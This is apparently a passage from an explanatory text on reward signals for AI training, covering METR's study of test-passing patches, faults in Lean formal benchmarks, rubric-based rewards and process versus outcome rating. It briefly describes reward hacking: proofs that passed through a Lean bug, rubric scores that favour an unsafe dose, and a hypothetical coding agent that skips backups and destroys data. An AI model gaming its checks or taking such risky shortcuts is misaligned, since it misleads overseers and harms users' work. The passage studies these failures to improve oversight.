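Even sound tests cover only part of what people want from code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It had four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

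The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which these tests were not meant to check. Others did not fix the original problem or broke other code, and tests are supposed to catch both of those failures.

The "half" is adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also gave the maintainers patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. If they approved 34% of a model's patches, that would therefore count as 50% of the human level. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

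METR found little sign of overly strict tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches across 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this, examined problems chosen because a strong model kept failing them. Most of a weak model's failures come from its own mistakes. As models improve, they solve most of the fair problems, so flawed tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A check accurate enough to train one model may therefore be too inaccurate to train a stronger one.

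### Formal proofs

Formal proof checking is the strictest kind of automatic check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses what people meant.

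This is harder than it sounds, because formal languages have their own conventions. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. Suppose a bank wants proof that a program never lets an account go below zero, and an engineer writes the balance as a natural number. The statement is then true of every program, including one that lets customers withdraw money they don't have, so even a valid proof of it would be useless to the bank.

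Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of formal problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In about 400 cases they also proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem. Many of the variants overlap, so these numbers do not give an error rate. One problem had assumptions that contradicted each other, which makes any conclusion provable.

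Training can also exploit faults in the checking software. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let a command report success without a properly verified proof, and at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Having a mathematician review the formal statements would not have helped in those cases, because the fault was in Lean.

### Rubrics

Most work has no test suite, but an expert can often list in advance what a good answer should contain. Such a list is called a rubric. It replaces one hard question, such as how good a medical answer is, with several easier ones, such as whether the answer names the symptoms that need emergency care. Once the expert has written the rubric, a less skilled person or a model can apply it to thousands of answers.

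A simple way to turn the list into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divide by the total:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check of a single correct answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

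Suppose a doctor writes a checklist for grading medical answers, with 5 points for naming the emergency symptoms, 3 for asking about other medicines and 1 for plain language. An answer that does all three but recommends ten times the safe dose scores 9 out of 9, because the doctor didn't think to list the dose. A safe answer that meets the first two criteria but uses technical language scores 8. Training on these scores would favour the dangerous answer, and more generally would push the model towards whatever is on the list. Someone reading the whole answer might have noticed the dose, but a rater who only ticks off criteria has nowhere to record it.

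Rubrics help most when raters would otherwise apply different standards, as the psychiatrists did with disclaimers. They help less when nobody can foresee how the work will go wrong, and training tends to produce mistakes that the earlier policy didn't make. Some criteria, such as "explains the risks clearly", still require the rater to make the hard judgement.

Training on rubrics has nonetheless had some success. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that would have passed a check of the final answer. These results suggest that rubrics add useful information. To find out what a particular rubric leaves out, experts would have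 to judge the trained policy's answers without using it.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Outcome checks reward correct answers even when the steps behind them are spurious. Suppose a policy can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. It will get about 70% right, and about one in seven of its correct answers will be a lucky guess that earns the same reward as a real solution.

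Luck of this kind averages out over many trajectories, but rare harm may not show up. Suppose a coding agent saves time by skipping backups, and this destroys data once in 1,000 tasks. Over 500 tasks, there is a 61% chance that no data is lost, in which case outcome ratings would favour skipping backups. A rater who read the agent's commands could object the first time it skipped one.

| Case | Rating the outcome | Rating the process |
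|---|---|---|
| A correct answer reached by guessing | Gets full credit | Loses credit if the record shows the guess |
| A risky step that happened to do no harm | Gets full credit | Loses credit if the rater recognises the risk |
| A convincing method that does not work | Fails | May get full credit |
| A sound method the rater does not know | Gets full credit | May lose credit |

A person can rate an outcome if she can recognise success, but to rate a process she has to know whether each step was sensible, which can take as much expertise as doing the work. A developer who doubts the raters' expertise therefore has a reason to prefer rating outcomes, except where a rare failure would be too harmful to wait for. Rating both catches more failures, but the second and third cases in the table still require the right rater or the right check.

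In mathematics, unusually, software can check the process as well as the result. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a method that translates individual steps of an ordinary written proof into Lean. The method counts a Lean proof as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original step, because a translation can drop an assumption or reverse an implication and still be provable. A person or another model has to judge whether the two match.

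### Work with no outcome to check

When work is meant to please the person rating it, that person's reaction is the outcome, and their rating is the right source of reward. This is true of the look of the client's footbridge, and it can be true of a poem or the tone of a letter.

Other work has consequences that nobody can trace back to it. A company that follows a strategic recommendation can't observe what would have happened if it had rejected it, and its profits also depend on many other things. Security work succeeds when it prevents break-ins, but a year without one may only mean that nobody tried. For the most dangerous mistakes, waiting for the outcome is unacceptable even when the outcome would be clear.

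A simulation can sometimes replace the missing outcome, but somebody has to judge whether it is realistic. Without a simulation, developers have to rely on ratings of the work itself. OpenAI uses trained reviewers to grade each solution as a whole in GDPVal, an evaluation that uses tasks written by experts in various fields. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.
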